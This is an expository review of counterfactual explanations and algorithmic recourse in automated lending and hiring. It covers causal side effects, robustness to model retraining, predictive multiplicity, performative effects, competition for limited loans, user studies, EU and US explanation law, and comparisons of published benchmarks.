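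Finally, people assume that the model stays the same, that moving further in the recommended direction never hurts, and that there are only two outcomes. A model might favour people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more, so someone who waits longer than recommended could lose the approval. Approved loans also differ in interest rate, and a counterfactual that leads to an expensive loan may give no information about how to get a cheap one.

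These arguments rely on invented cases, so they show that the assumptions can fail but not how often they do. Later work has measured two of the problems, side effects and changes to the model.

### When one change brings another

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a borrower with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000. The bank approves anyone whose salary plus five times their savings reaches $225,000. The nearest counterfactuals would be a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so a raise to $85,000 would also add $3,000 to the borrower's savings, and the two changes together are just enough for approval. The $25,000 raise in the salary counterfactual is two and a half times the $10,000 needed.

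To predict such side effects, they use a structural causal model. It has an equation for each feature, which calculates the feature from its causes and a personal term for everything else about the individual. For the loan applicant, suppose that taking a job changes income by a fixed amount c:

income = personal term + c × (1 if an employee, otherwise 0)

The calculation then has three steps:

1. Work out the personal term from the current file. The applicant is self-employed and earns 30, so it is 30.
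2. Carry out the action by setting employment to "employee".
3. Recalculate everything that depends on employment. Income becomes 30 + c.

The next table shows what the applicant should do for three values of c. Effort is 1 for a change of employment, plus 1 for each £10,000 the applicant must earn beyond what the job brings.

| Effect of the job on income | Score after taking the job | Further rise needed | Effort by this route | Easiest route |
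|---|---|---|---|---|
| +8 | 0.86 | none | 1.0 | take the job |
| none | 0.70 | 5 | 1.5 | take the job and earn 5 more |
| −6 | 0.58 | 11 | 2.1 | stay self-employed and earn 20 more, effort 2.0 |

In every row, the nearest counterfactual is an employee with an income of 35, because the search does not use c. As advice, this is right only in the middle row. In the top row, a person who followed it would do more than necessary, since the job alone would be enough. In the bottom row, they would take the wrong action.

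Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, a person who makes the changes in a counterfactual reaches that exact input only if the changed features don't affect others. Otherwise the person must also keep the other features from changing, which can itself take effort. Suppose a self-employed person has to borrow £1 for every £5 of extra income. Raising income to 50 then raises debt from 4 to 8, and the score reaches only 0.6. To reach the counterfactual input, the applicant would also have to pay off £4,000 of debt, a step missing from the explanation.

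Their alternative, MINT, searches for the set of actions that requires the least effort instead of the nearest input. It also distinguishes whether a feature can change from whether a person can change it directly, which an ordinary list of changeable features does not. For example, people can't directly change their credit score, but it may rise when they save more, so a search should allow the score to change without recommending that someone change it. Race is different because no action can affect it.

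The paper tests this on German credit data. For a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow 1,938 over 24 months, the nearest counterfactual required him to be 38. MINT's solution was to wait one year and ask for 800 less, which would also shorten the loan to 22 months. Across 50 people, the actions based on nearest counterfactuals took on average 39% more effort than MINT's for a logistic regression, and 65% more for a decision tree. MINT can't do worse in this comparison, because its search includes the other actions and both use the same causal model. The percentages therefore show how much extra effort people would make if that model were right, and the model is a set of linear equations fitted to the data.

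*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a review, notes that the full causal model is often unavailable, and cites a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without it. Data alone often can't settle which feature causes which. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mortgage applicant whose data fit two causal models equally well, one in which savings reduce debt and one in which debt prevents saving. The easiest action under each model fails under the other, but a slightly harder action that changes both savings and debt works under both.

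Li and colleagues tested this approach on artificial data with 20 features and 1,000 people, where they knew the true causes. When an action had to work under every causal graph that fitted the data, the program found one for 341 people, and it worked for 251 of them. When the action could fail under some of the graphs, the program found one for 436 people, but it worked for only 184. The looser rule therefore raised the failure rate from 26% to 58%, and fewer people succeeded. It presumably let the program choose easier but riskier actions even for people who already had a safe one. Under the stricter rule, 26% of actions failed despite passing a check under every candidate graph, possibly because the equations within each graph are also estimates.

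The causal objection doesn't apply to uses that Wachter and colleagues said need no causal model, such as checking a file for errors and contesting a decision. For checking a file, they also note that the L1 distance corresponds to a Laplace distribution, in which small errors are common and large ones rare. On that assumption, the nearest counterfactual is the most likely set of mistakes that could have turned an approval into a refusal, although clerical errors such as a dropped zero aren't proportional to the spread of incomes. The counterfactual also saves the applicant from checking what may be tens of thousands of records.

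Karimi and colleagues suggest calling such explanations "contrastive" instead, arguing that a counterfactual in the causal sense must include the consequences of the change.

### No margin for error

A nearest counterfactual lies on the decision boundary, or just beyond it, because an input further past the boundary could be moved closer to the original without changing the decision. An applicant who becomes an employee with an income of 35 scores exactly 0.8. If the lender raises its threshold to 0.85 in the meantime, it refuses the application again, and the applicant needs another £2,500 a year.

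Retraining has a similar effect even if the lender doesn't mean to be stricter. If the new model's score for this applicant is as likely to be lower as higher, the chance of a second refusal is one half. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2026) defines a robust counterfactual as the closest input that a randomly chosen future model would approve with probability at least p. Suppose retraining shifts the loan applicant's score by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 0.05.

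| Required chance of approval | Score needed now | Income as an employee | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.800 | 35.0 | 1.50 |
| 84% | 0.850 | 37.5 | 1.75 |
| 95% | 0.882 | 39.1 | 1.91 |
| 99% | 0.916 | 40.8 | 2.08 |

Imperfect execution has the same effect as a change in the model. Barocas and colleagues point out that people may fall short of a target or overshoot it. If the applicant aims for 35 and the actual income varies around that target with a standard deviation of 2, half of such attempts fail even if the model stays the same. The shift in the score is equivalent to an uncertainty of 2.5 in income, so the two uncertainties combine to √(2.5² + 2²) = 3.2. For a 95% chance of approval, the applicant then has to aim for 40.3. This target is at a distance of 2.03, about a third further than the nearest counterfactual.

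The even chance is a baseline rather than a measurement, since an update can move the boundary for or against everyone at once. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which recommendations failed after the data changed over time or between places, and others in which retraining on the same data was enough to invalidate them.

How large the margin must be depends on which future models count as possible. Some methods allow any model whose parameters lie within a fixed distance of the current ones. Ganesh and colleagues show that this usually includes bad models that no lender would deploy, so applicants have to change more than they need to. Another common definition allows only models whose predictions for the person stay close to the current one. This leaves out good models whose predictions differ sharply, so the guarantee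 is too weak. Ganesh and colleagues prefer the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose error is within a small tolerance of the current model's.

### Satisfying several models at once

Equally accurate models can disagree about individuals, a situation known as predictive multiplicity. Suppose the lender could replace its score with a second one that is just as accurate overall and uses the same threshold of 0.8:

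score = 0.025 × income + 0.1 (if an employee) − 0.05 × debt

| Changed input | Distance | Current score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| self-employed, income 40 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| employee, income 35 | 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.775 |
| employee, income 36 | 1.6 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| self-employed, income 50 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 1.05 |

The top two rows are the nearest counterfactuals for the second model and the current one, and each fails under the other model. The nearest input that satisfies both is an employee with an income of 36. Satisfying both models requires £1,000 more income than the current model's nearest counterfactual, which adds 0.1 to the distance.

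Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, automates this for any finite list of models, including lists that mix neural networks with decision trees. The user sets a budget for the total change, and the program looks for the input within it that makes the lowest of the models' scores as high as possible. It does so by playing a game against an imaginary opponent who picks the least favourable model:

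1. Give all n models equal weight.
2. Find the change within the budget that has the smallest weighted loss, where a model's loss is larger the lower its score.
3. Multiply each model's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescale the weights so that they sum to 1. Models that the latest change failed to satisfy now count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds.

If the problem is convex, the average of the T changes has a worst-case loss within 2B√(ln n / T) of the best possible, where n is the number of models and B is the largest loss a model can have. Any error in step 2 adds to this. With ten models and a largest loss of 1, getting within 0.05 of the best takes about 3,700 rounds by this formula. In the experiments, however, the program could find valid changes before the gap reached its target. The guarantee doesn't hold for neural networks, because the program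 may not find the best change in step 2.

With a fixed budget, requiring robustness means the method can't help some people. A budget of 1.5 is enough for the loan applicant under the current model, but no change within that budget satisfies both models, and the best one leaves the lower score at 0.775. Jabbari found that larger budgets generally helped and that requiring agreement among more diverse models could substantially reduce success.

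Published figures for these costs deserve some caution. *RecourseBench* (2026) reran earlier methods, including ROAR, which protects against bounded changes in a model's parameters. For ROAR, 36 of 72 results came within 15% of the published value. Average validity mostly matched, but the costs often differed. For SNS, another robust method, 17 of 36 results were close enough to pass. One of these was on German credit data, where none of the SNS counterfactuals failed after the model was retrained without one of its records, which is a very mild update.

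Ganesh and colleagues object to robust methods because they can be unfair, as well as because of the larger changes they require. An input stays approved under many future models only if it lies where approved cases clearly outnumber refused ones, and such regions mostly reflect how the majority of applicants live. Robust advice therefore leaves people fewer options and tends to widen the gaps between groups. To test this, they took 39 datasets, trained a model on half of each, and generated recommendations. They then trained 100 replacement models on the other half and kept those with similar accuracy.

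They propose that the lender share the burden by choosing, from equally good replacement models, one that approves applicants who followed its earlier advice. In the loan example, a lender that told applicants to become employees with an income of 35 could keep the current score rather than switch to the second one, without losing accuracy. If three candidate models each have an independent 50% chance of approving a given applicant, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. However, the lender has to use the same model for everyone, so it can't give all its applicants that chance at once.

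Wachter and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement, in which the lender agrees by contract to grant the loan to anyone who meets the terms of the counterfactual within a set period. This shifts all the risk of retraining from the applicant to the lender, which may have to make loans that its newer model would reject.

### When the advice changes the data

König and colleagues study how a model can also change because people follow the advice. In their example, a company screens applicants for programming jobs with a model that has learned to favour people with a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code. Rejected applicants could earn the degree, which would make them better programmers, or install a tool that posts trivial updates to GitHub every day. If many install the tool, activity stops being a sign of skill, the next model no longer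 uses it, and the people who followed the advice are rejected again.

The same could happen with the loan. Suppose the lender approves a group of applicants if at least 80% of them are likely to repay, and 90% of employees with an income of 35 do. Some self-employed people then arrange to become employees of a friend's company, on paper only, and 60% of them repay. If a is the share of genuine employees in the group, the overall repayment rate is

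0.9a + 0.6(1 − a)

This falls below 80% once a drops below two thirds. When more than a third of the group are employees on paper only, a retrained model that can't distinguish them from real employees refuses everyone with that profile, including people who have had ordinary jobs all along.

König and colleagues call a recommendation performatively valid if the best model after retraining still approves the people who followed it, however many of them there are. They prove that this holds when, given a person's new features, knowing which action the person took would not help predict the outcome. This condition can fail when people act on a mere symptom of being qualified, such as GitHub activity. It can also fail when the symptom determines who gets which advice, even if the advice is to earn a degree, because the advice then carries information about the person.

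They compared three kinds of recommendation. Nearest counterfactuals and causal recourse both aim to change the prediction, and both often failed after the model was retrained. Improvement-focused recourse looks for the easiest action that makes the person likely to be qualified, and it stayed valid in a wide range of settings. The causal calculation from the loan example therefore isn't enough by itself, because it correctly predicts that a job that exists only on paper will raise the score by 0.3, and would recommend one if it were the easiest option. But improvement-focused recourse requires knowing what causes repayment as well as what causes income and debt, and most lenders couldn't claim to know both.

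### Competing for a fixed number of loans

Applicants who honestly improve can still be refused if the number of loans is limited. Suppose a lender has money for 40 loans and 100 applicants, and a score of 0.8 separates the top 40 from the rest. Thirty of the rejected applicants follow their counterfactuals and reach exactly 0.8. The original 40 still score higher and get all the loans, so the lender refuses all 30, although it hasn't changed its scoring model.

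Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, tested this on four real and two artificial datasets, usually with places for 40% of applicants. When everyone aimed for the old threshold, they spent effort but hardly any more of them were accepted than if they had done nothing. On a set of US census records, aiming higher by raising the limit on each person's change from 0.25 to 1.5 increased the share of initially rejected people who got a place from 9.6% to 51.4%. It also raised the average effort per person from 0.05 to 1.11. Giving everyone the same, well-chosen target achieved about the same success with an average effort of 0.61.

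These success rates don't account for the applicants who are displaced. When the number of places is fixed, each rejected applicant who gets in takes the place of someone who would otherwise have been accepted. The number of places also limits the success rate. If there are 40 places and 60 people are initially rejected, at most two thirds of those 60 can succeed, whatever they do.

Applicants also do better when fewer of their rivals follow the advice. On German credit data, when all the rejected applicants followed it, 31.2% of them were accepted. When each had a 50% chance of following it, total effort halved, but that share fell only to 20.9%.

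It can make sense to advise some people not to try to change the decision. On one artificial dataset, Jabbari compared a policy that chose whom to advise with one that gave the same targets to everybody who could reach them. Advising all of them raised the success rate only from 13.9% to 14.4%, while the effort spent on failed attempts more than doubled. But choosing whom to advise creates its own inequality. On the Adult data, the policy gave recommendations to 84% of the men who could have reached the original threshold and 67% of the women. Compared with no advice, the share of rejected men who got a place rose by 23 percentage points, and the share of rejected women by 11.

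## Do these explanations serve the people who receive them and satisfy the law?

Wachter and colleagues also intended counterfactual explanations to help people understand and contest a decision. Researchers can test whether people understand a model better after reading "an income of 50 would have been enough", but for years they rarely did.

### How rarely anyone asked the users

Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, surveyed 117 papers that together proposed 100 methods. Only 36 papers included any user study. Twenty-five tested the paper's own method, and seven compared one method with another. The abstract gives the share of tested methods as 21%, which seems to be 25 out of the 117 papers; out of the 100 methods, it would be 25%. Many of the studies had too few participants or unsuitable statistics, and the share of papers with user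 studies was falling as the field grew.

Designers justify proximity and sparsity by appealing to what people find helpful. Keane and colleagues knew of no user study showing which distance measure matches people's sense of closeness. For sparsity, people in experiments at the University of Ulm rated explanations with two or three changes well above those with one. Methods such as GeCo, which are designed to find a single change, may therefore produce explanations that users don't especially want.

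More recent studies have larger samples. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) analysed ratings from 206 people, who scored counterfactuals for overall satisfaction and for seven qualities, including feasibility, completeness and trust. Sparsity and proximity did not fully account for people's preferences, and more detailed explanations did not necessarily satisfy them less. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) collected ratings of 85 counterfactuals from 167 people. Each person rated 12, so about 24 people rated each counterfactual.

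However, both studies record opinions, and someone can find an explanation satisfying without being able to predict what the model would do with the next applicant.

### Feeling informed and being able to predict

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, measured both. Their 127 volunteers used a simulated app that calculated whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app applied a standard formula to five features: units drunk, body weight, drinking time, gender, and whether the person's stomach was full or empty.

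In the training phase, participants guessed the app's answer for a series of people, with eight cases for each feature. After each guess, they saw the correct answer with one of three texts. The counterfactual text might say that John would have been under the limit with three units instead of five, and the causal text that he was over the limit because he drank five. The control text gave only the result. In the testing phase, they predicted the app's answers for new people, without feedback or explanations.

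Participants predicted more accurately with counterfactual explanations than with the control text, but no more accurately than with causal explanations. They still found the counterfactual explanations more satisfying and trusted them more than the causal ones. The lack of improvement over causal explanations is surprising because the counterfactual contains more information. "Over the limit because of five units" gives a value on one side of the boundary, while "three instead of five" gives a value on each side. Participants apparently didn't use the extra value to predict better.

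They also understood categorical features more easily than continuous ones, but most search methods select explanations without regard to this distinction. If the result carries over to loans, an applicant would learn more from "if you had been an employee" than from "if your income had been 50".

Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a more worrying result. Some users of a simulated insulin app saw rules contrasting its advice with an alternative. They reported understanding the app better than users who saw no explanations, but they were no better at predicting its advice and tended to follow it even when it was wrong. That kind of trust makes it harder for someone to judge whether to contest a refusal.

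*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022) found that, in an abstract task, people learned more from the closest counterfactuals than from plausible ones. This may be partly because plausible counterfactuals often change extra features, as when debt rose along with income in the loan example, which obscures the change that mattered. People also have no sense of what a normal case looks like in an abstract task, so plausible counterfactuals may teach better when the subject is familiar.

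### The European right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that it gave them no binding right to an explanation. The word "explanation" appears only in Recital 71, in the preamble, which guides interpretation but creates no duties. Articles 13 to 15 do require "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues read this as a general description of the system, which a company could put in a privacy notice, and guidance from European data protection authorities supported their reading. On that reading, a lender didn't have to tell a refused applicant which data had decided the case. They therefore proposed that companies go beyond the law and give counterfactual explanations to anyone who asked,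 whatever the decision.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union took a broader view of the law. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The firm told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed indicated very good credit. A court in Vienna had to decide what else the firm had to tell her. The court's expert recommended disclosing the formula, the value CK received for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers.

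The judgment of 27 February 2025 holds that Article 15 grants "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. Even if its model is complicated, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used. Neither a formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible.

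One sentence of the judgment by the Court of Justice of the European Union comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations. For profiling like CK's, the Vienna court "could, inter alia, find" that telling her how far different data would have changed the result is transparent and intelligible enough. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), uses the phrase "could in particular be appropriate".

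Both wordings permit this kind of statement but don't require it. The judgment doesn't mention the nearest counterfactual, how many a company should give, who should choose them, or which distance to use. A lender could arguably comply by stating either that an income of 50 would have been enough or that each extra £1,000 of income adds 0.02 to the score.

A single counterfactual would probably not be enough on its own, because the person must be able to understand which data the company used, including any that the counterfactual leaves unchanged. The lender would have to add at least a list of the data used. In CK's case, Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain how it arrived at a result so different from the one it had disclosed.

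Under the judgment, the right to check whether personal data are correct comes from a different part of Article 15, which gives people access to the data themselves. The judgment also requires a company that claims a trade secret to show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally ruled out access where it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court of Justice of the European Union found this incompatible with the GDPR.

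### Newer duties in Europe and the American rule

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive has a lower threshold, as Górski (2026) points out in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*. Its Article 18(8) applies whenever a credit assessment merely involves automated processing of personal data. The consumer can then ask for human intervention, a review, and a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the processing's logic, risks and effect on the decision. Member states had to apply these rules from 20 November 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), so courts have had almost no time to interpret them.

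Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that rely on the output of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Anyone seriously harmed by such a decision can ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A counterfactual might supply one of those elements, but it doesn't describe the system's role. Article 86 doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the right, so Górski concludes that credit applicants must rely on the directive.

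None of these texts names a technical method, so researchers have tried to work out what each requires. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) translates the Act's duties into requirements for faithfulness, robustness and limited complexity. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) concludes that different fields of law require explanations with different properties, and that existing methods fall short, especially on correctness and on estimates of their own confidence. Counterfactual explanations do better than most on correctness in one narrow sense, because their validity is easy to check.

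The United States has no general right to an explanation, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 interpreting this to mean that a lender can't use its model's complexity as an excuse for not complying. The Bureau withdrew the circulars on 12 May 2025, but the statute still requires lenders to give reasons. Colorado will require explanations of consequential decisions from 1 January 2027.

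A counterfactual can't simply stand in for these reasons, because the smallest change may not involve the feature that counted most against the applicant.

### What one true counterfactual can hide

Suppose a self-employed woman has an income of 46, and her file records a debt of 4. Her score is 0.72, so the lender refuses her a loan. The debt figure is a clerical error, since she owes 2, and the lender's model unlawfully adds 0.1 to every man's score. Distances in the table are measured as in the loan example, with a change of sex counted as 1.

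| Change to her file | Score | Distance | What she would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| income 50 | 0.80 | 0.4 | she needs £4,000 more income |
| debt 2 | 0.82 | 1.0 | the wrong debt figure decided the case |
| male | 0.82 | 1.0 | her sex decided the case |
| employee | 1.02 | 1.0 | self-employment counts heavily against her |

Any one of the four changes would get her the loan. A search for the nearest counterfactual returns only the first, and she has no grounds to contest that. A US lender that relied on this search would also leave out self-employment, which lowers her score by 0.3 and is arguably a principal reason for the refusal.

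Restricting the search to useful advice makes this worse because it keeps sex fixed. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that the features a decision-maker isn't allowed to use are often hard for people to change. In their example, a job applicant called Kenji would have been hired either if he had one more year of experience or if he were white. They argue that he should be able to rely on the second counterfactual even if the first is closer.

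Testing each protected feature separately isn't enough either. Suppose the model adds 0.05 for men and 0.05 for white applicants, and this applicant is a black woman. Changing either feature alone gives 0.77, which is still a refusal, but changing both gives 0.82, which is an approval. With k protected yes-or-no features, there are 2ᵏ − 1 combinations to test, or seven for three features and 1,023 for ten. Huang and Grote treat this growth as a serious drawback, but a program that can query the model freely can easily run a thousand queries, and deciding what counts as an unlawful ground is harder.

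Employers' software rejected Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, for low-skilled service jobs after he did badly on personality tests. The counterfactual "if you had scored higher, you would have got an interview" supported his discrimination complaint only together with evidence that his condition had lowered his score and reports showing that it hadn't affected his work, so the same counterfactual might not help another candidate.

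Even a complete set of tests can miss indirect discrimination. If a model uses postcodes that closely follow race, but not race itself, changing the race recorded in a person's file has no effect on the decision. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that counterfactuals don't provide the statistical evidence needed to assess a model for racial bias. Such an assessment requires the outcomes of many people.

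The debt error is just as easy to miss. The search returns a £4,000 increase in income because that is a smaller change on the MAD scale than the £1,600 debt reduction that would also change the decision. The applicant sees that her income is recorded correctly and has no reason to check the debt. The nearest counterfactual can save someone from checking a long file, as Wachter and colleagues hoped, but only if it happens to include the feature that was recorded incorrectly. Huang and Grote recommend showing people their records and asking them to confirm the entries, which is simpler and finds more errors.

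A lender could also exploit the choice of counterfactual. Many are true at once, so it could give the one least likely to cause trouble without making a false statement.

### Can a counterfactual show that the decision was wrong?

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) prove a more basic limit in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. They call a decision correct if it follows from applying the lender's chosen threshold to the person's true probability of repaying, given their features. Suppose the woman with an income of 46 learns that an otherwise identical applicant with 50 would get the loan, and everyone agrees that the two cases are similar enough to deserve the same decision. The model must then be wrong about one of them, but the mistake may be approving the applicant with 50, so the counterfactual isn't enough to overturn her refusal.

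The proof is about accuracy, and Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately left discrimination out of it. A refusal that depends on an applicant's sex can be unlawful whether or not she would have repaid, so their result is compatible with Huang and Grote's argument about Kenji.

They describe three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision. The first is a correction to the person's data that changes the model's output, such as replacing a wrong debt figure with the true value of 2. The second is a relevant fact that the model never considered, such as a student's handwritten notes and early drafts in a cheating case. The third is disagreement among equally good models. If the lender's own training procedure produces 100 models, of which 30 would approve the applicant and 70 would refuse her, at least 30 of them must be wrong about her, whichever answer is right. This gives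 the lender a reason to look at her case again, but it doesn't mean that her refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong, because the figure describes the procedure that produced the models.

Górski makes a broader objection, calling technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" that formally satisfies transparency rules but gives consumers nothing they can use. Górski proposes replacing them with a justification that sets out the facts, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and an argument connecting them to the refusal. A judge who relies on an expert must still give reasons, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should do the same. The evidence for this objection comes mostly from studies in which lawyers struggled with highlighted text and similar output, so it is weaker evidence against a plain sentence about income. Still, "an income of 50 would have been enough" does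 not explain why the lender should require 50 from a self-employed person and only 35 from an employee.

Huang and Grote, and Freiesleben and colleagues, propose similar remedies that let people put a limited number of their own questions to the model. The applicant in the table could ask "what if I were a man?" and "what if my debt were 2?", and the two answers would expose both problems that the nearest counterfactual hid. Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably already entitles people to this, although the Dun & Bradstreet judgment doesn't address it. Wachter and colleagues had suggested something close to this in 2017, an online service through which individuals or auditors could request counterfactuals.

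If applicants could query the original loan model and see its score, they could work out every weight from four well-chosen queries, so the lender would need to limit the number of queries. Applicants would then have to choose their queries well, and many wouldn't know what to ask. Huang and Grote suggest caseworkers who know the law and the model, but leave open how much expense is reasonable. A lender could protect its model better by returning only "granted" or "refused", and an applicant could still discover that her sex or a wrong debt figure had decided the case.

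## What do the benchmarks and surveys conclude?

A lender that wants to offer counterfactual explanations has to choose a program to find them. The papers that introduce these programs are a poor guide, because most test their own method against a few others on data their authors chose. Benchmarks are meant to help with the choice by running many methods on the same cases and models, and surveys are meant to organize the methods.

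*CARLA* (Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues, 2021) compared 11 methods on the Adult and COMPAS data and on Give Me Some Credit, a set of 150,000 credit records. The comparison covered every case that a logistic regression or a small neural network had refused. *A Framework and Benchmarking Study for Counterfactual Generating Methods on Tabular Data* (Mazzine and Martens, 2021) tested ten approaches on 22 datasets with nine measures. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 methods on 18 datasets. *Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) covered the most methods, 27, but used only four datasets and at most 50 refused people per test.

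Brughmans and colleagues compared four versions of NICE with six other methods on 40 datasets. They included only methods that are model-agnostic, handle categorical features and have usable code, though they implemented two simple ones themselves. SEDC, GeCo, DiCE and the What-If rule qualified. They excluded Growing Spheres because it handles only numerical features, and MACE because its code restricts how categories are stored. NICE did best on sparsity, proximity and plausibility, but there was a trade-off between plausibility and the other two, so no single version can be expected to do best on all three.

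Pawelczyk et al., Furman et al. and Ahmed et al. all conclude that no method is best on every measure. Their benchmarks include Wachter et al.'s penalty method but not SEDC, NICE or GeCo. The NICE comparison includes those three but not the penalty method, so these results can't be used to rank all four methods.

### The penalty method against random search

Two of the benchmarks test both the penalty method and Growing Spheres. The table gives the share of refused people for whom each method found a valid counterfactual. The benchmarks report this share as "success rate" or "validity", but it is closer to coverage because failed searches count against a method.

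| Data and model | CARLA: penalty method | CARLA: Growing Spheres | Recourse Bench: penalty method | Recourse Bench: Growing Spheres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, linear | 100% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| Adult, neural network | 50% | 100% | 44% | 100% |
| COMPAS, linear | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| COMPAS, neural network | 66% | 100% | 74% | 100% |
| Credit, linear | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
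| Credit, neural network | 100% | 100% | 70% | 100% |

Growing Spheres never failed, and most of the penalty method's failures were on neural networks. In CARLA, the penalty method took at most 0.03 seconds per person wherever it always succeeded, but averaged 15.7 seconds on the Adult network and 10.9 on the COMPAS network. If the failures accounted for all of that time, each took about 31 seconds on Adult and 32 on COMPAS. These times are so close that the failed searches probably hit a time limit of about half a minute. A longer search or a different schedule for λ might have made some of them succeed.

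The gap between 100% and 68% on the linear Adult model probably has more to do with how the tests treat fixed features. CARLA counts a counterfactual as a success even if it changes a feature listed as fixed, and records the violation separately. On that model, the penalty method changed an average of 0.94 fixed features (age, sex or race) per person. Ahmed and colleagues list the penalty method among those that can hold features fixed, and they fix sex and age on Adult, so their version could change fewer features to find a counterfactual.

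### Closer, or fewer changes?

Recourse Bench also reports average distances for the linear models, with every data column scaled from 0 to 1.

| Data | Penalty method: columns changed | Penalty method: L2 | Growing Spheres: columns changed | Growing Spheres: L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 4.0 | 0.08 | 16.6 | 3.96 |
| Boston housing | 9.8 | 0.28 | 3.4 | 1.69 |
| COMPAS | 1.0 | 0.16 | 1.4 | 0.49 |
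| Credit | 7.7 | 0.13 | 2.5 | 1.50 |

The penalty method finds closer counterfactuals than Growing Spheres by L2 distance on all four datasets, and on Credit they are nearly 12 times closer. But Growing Spheres changes fewer columns on Boston housing and Credit, so which method looks better on those two datasets depends on the measure reported.

Growing Spheres can leave unnecessary changes in its counterfactuals, and Pawelczyk and colleagues measured how many. They undid each change on its own and counted those that could be undone without losing the new decision. Growing Spheres left an average of about four such changes on Adult and between five and seven on the credit data. The penalty method wasn't reliably better, with 1.7 to 4.5 on Adult and about six on the credit data. DiCE, which has its own step for undoing small changes, left fewer than one everywhere.

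Growing Spheres was the fastest method in CARLA, at about 0.01 seconds per person, and Pawelczyk and colleagues expected smarter sampling to bring its counterfactuals much closer to the original inputs. Recourse Bench offers some support for this. EMC-COLS, a later heuristic that also needs only predictions, succeeded for everyone on all four datasets. On the linear models, its L2 distances were between an eighth and about a third of those for Growing Spheres. It took around two seconds per person, compared with at most 0.12 for Growing Spheres. A benchmark whose only query-based search is Growing Spheres therefore understates how well query-based search can perform.

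The evidence in CEL on the penalty method is more limited. Furman and colleagues write that the method "dominates across all metrics" for regression, where the model predicts a number and the search tries to raise it by a fifth of its range. But they compared it with only one other method there, CEARM, and they describe the two as about equally accurate. The penalty method was nine times faster, and its counterfactuals lay in denser regions of the data. Their main chart for classification omits the penalty method.

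### Averaging over the successes

When a method finds no counterfactual for someone, there is no distance to measure, so benchmarks usually average over the successes. This favors methods that fail on hard cases. Suppose a lender refuses ten applicants, five close to approval and five far from it. A method that finds counterfactuals only for the five close applicants will have a shorter average distance than one that finds the same five counterfactuals and also succeeds on the other applicants.

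| | Five near applicants | Five far applicants | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|
| nearest possible | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.50 |
| method A | 1.1 | 4.4 | 2.75 |
| method B | 1.5 | no answer | 1.50 |

Method B does worse than method A for every applicant but has a better average. It even appears to do better than the nearest possible counterfactuals.

This happens in the published tables. On the linear COMPAS model in Recourse Bench, Gravitational has the lowest average L2 distance, 0.119, but it succeeded for five people out of 50. AR-LIME runs the integer program of Ustun and colleagues on a linear approximation of the model. Pawelczyk and colleagues rank it among the strongest methods for changing few features, but on the neural networks it succeeded for 28% of people on Adult, 53% on COMPAS and 7% on Give Me Some Credit.

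Ahmed and colleagues repeated their COMPAS test on four random samples of people, which gives a rough check of how large the effect is.

| Method, COMPAS neural network | Main test: success | Main test: L2 | Four samples: success | Four samples: L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| penalty method | 74% | 0.070 | 87.5% | 0.119 |
| FACE | 84% | 0.073 | 91% | 0.123 |
| CoGS | 100% | 0.216 | 100% | 0.194 |
| EMC-COLS | 100% | 0.246 | 100% | 0.227 |

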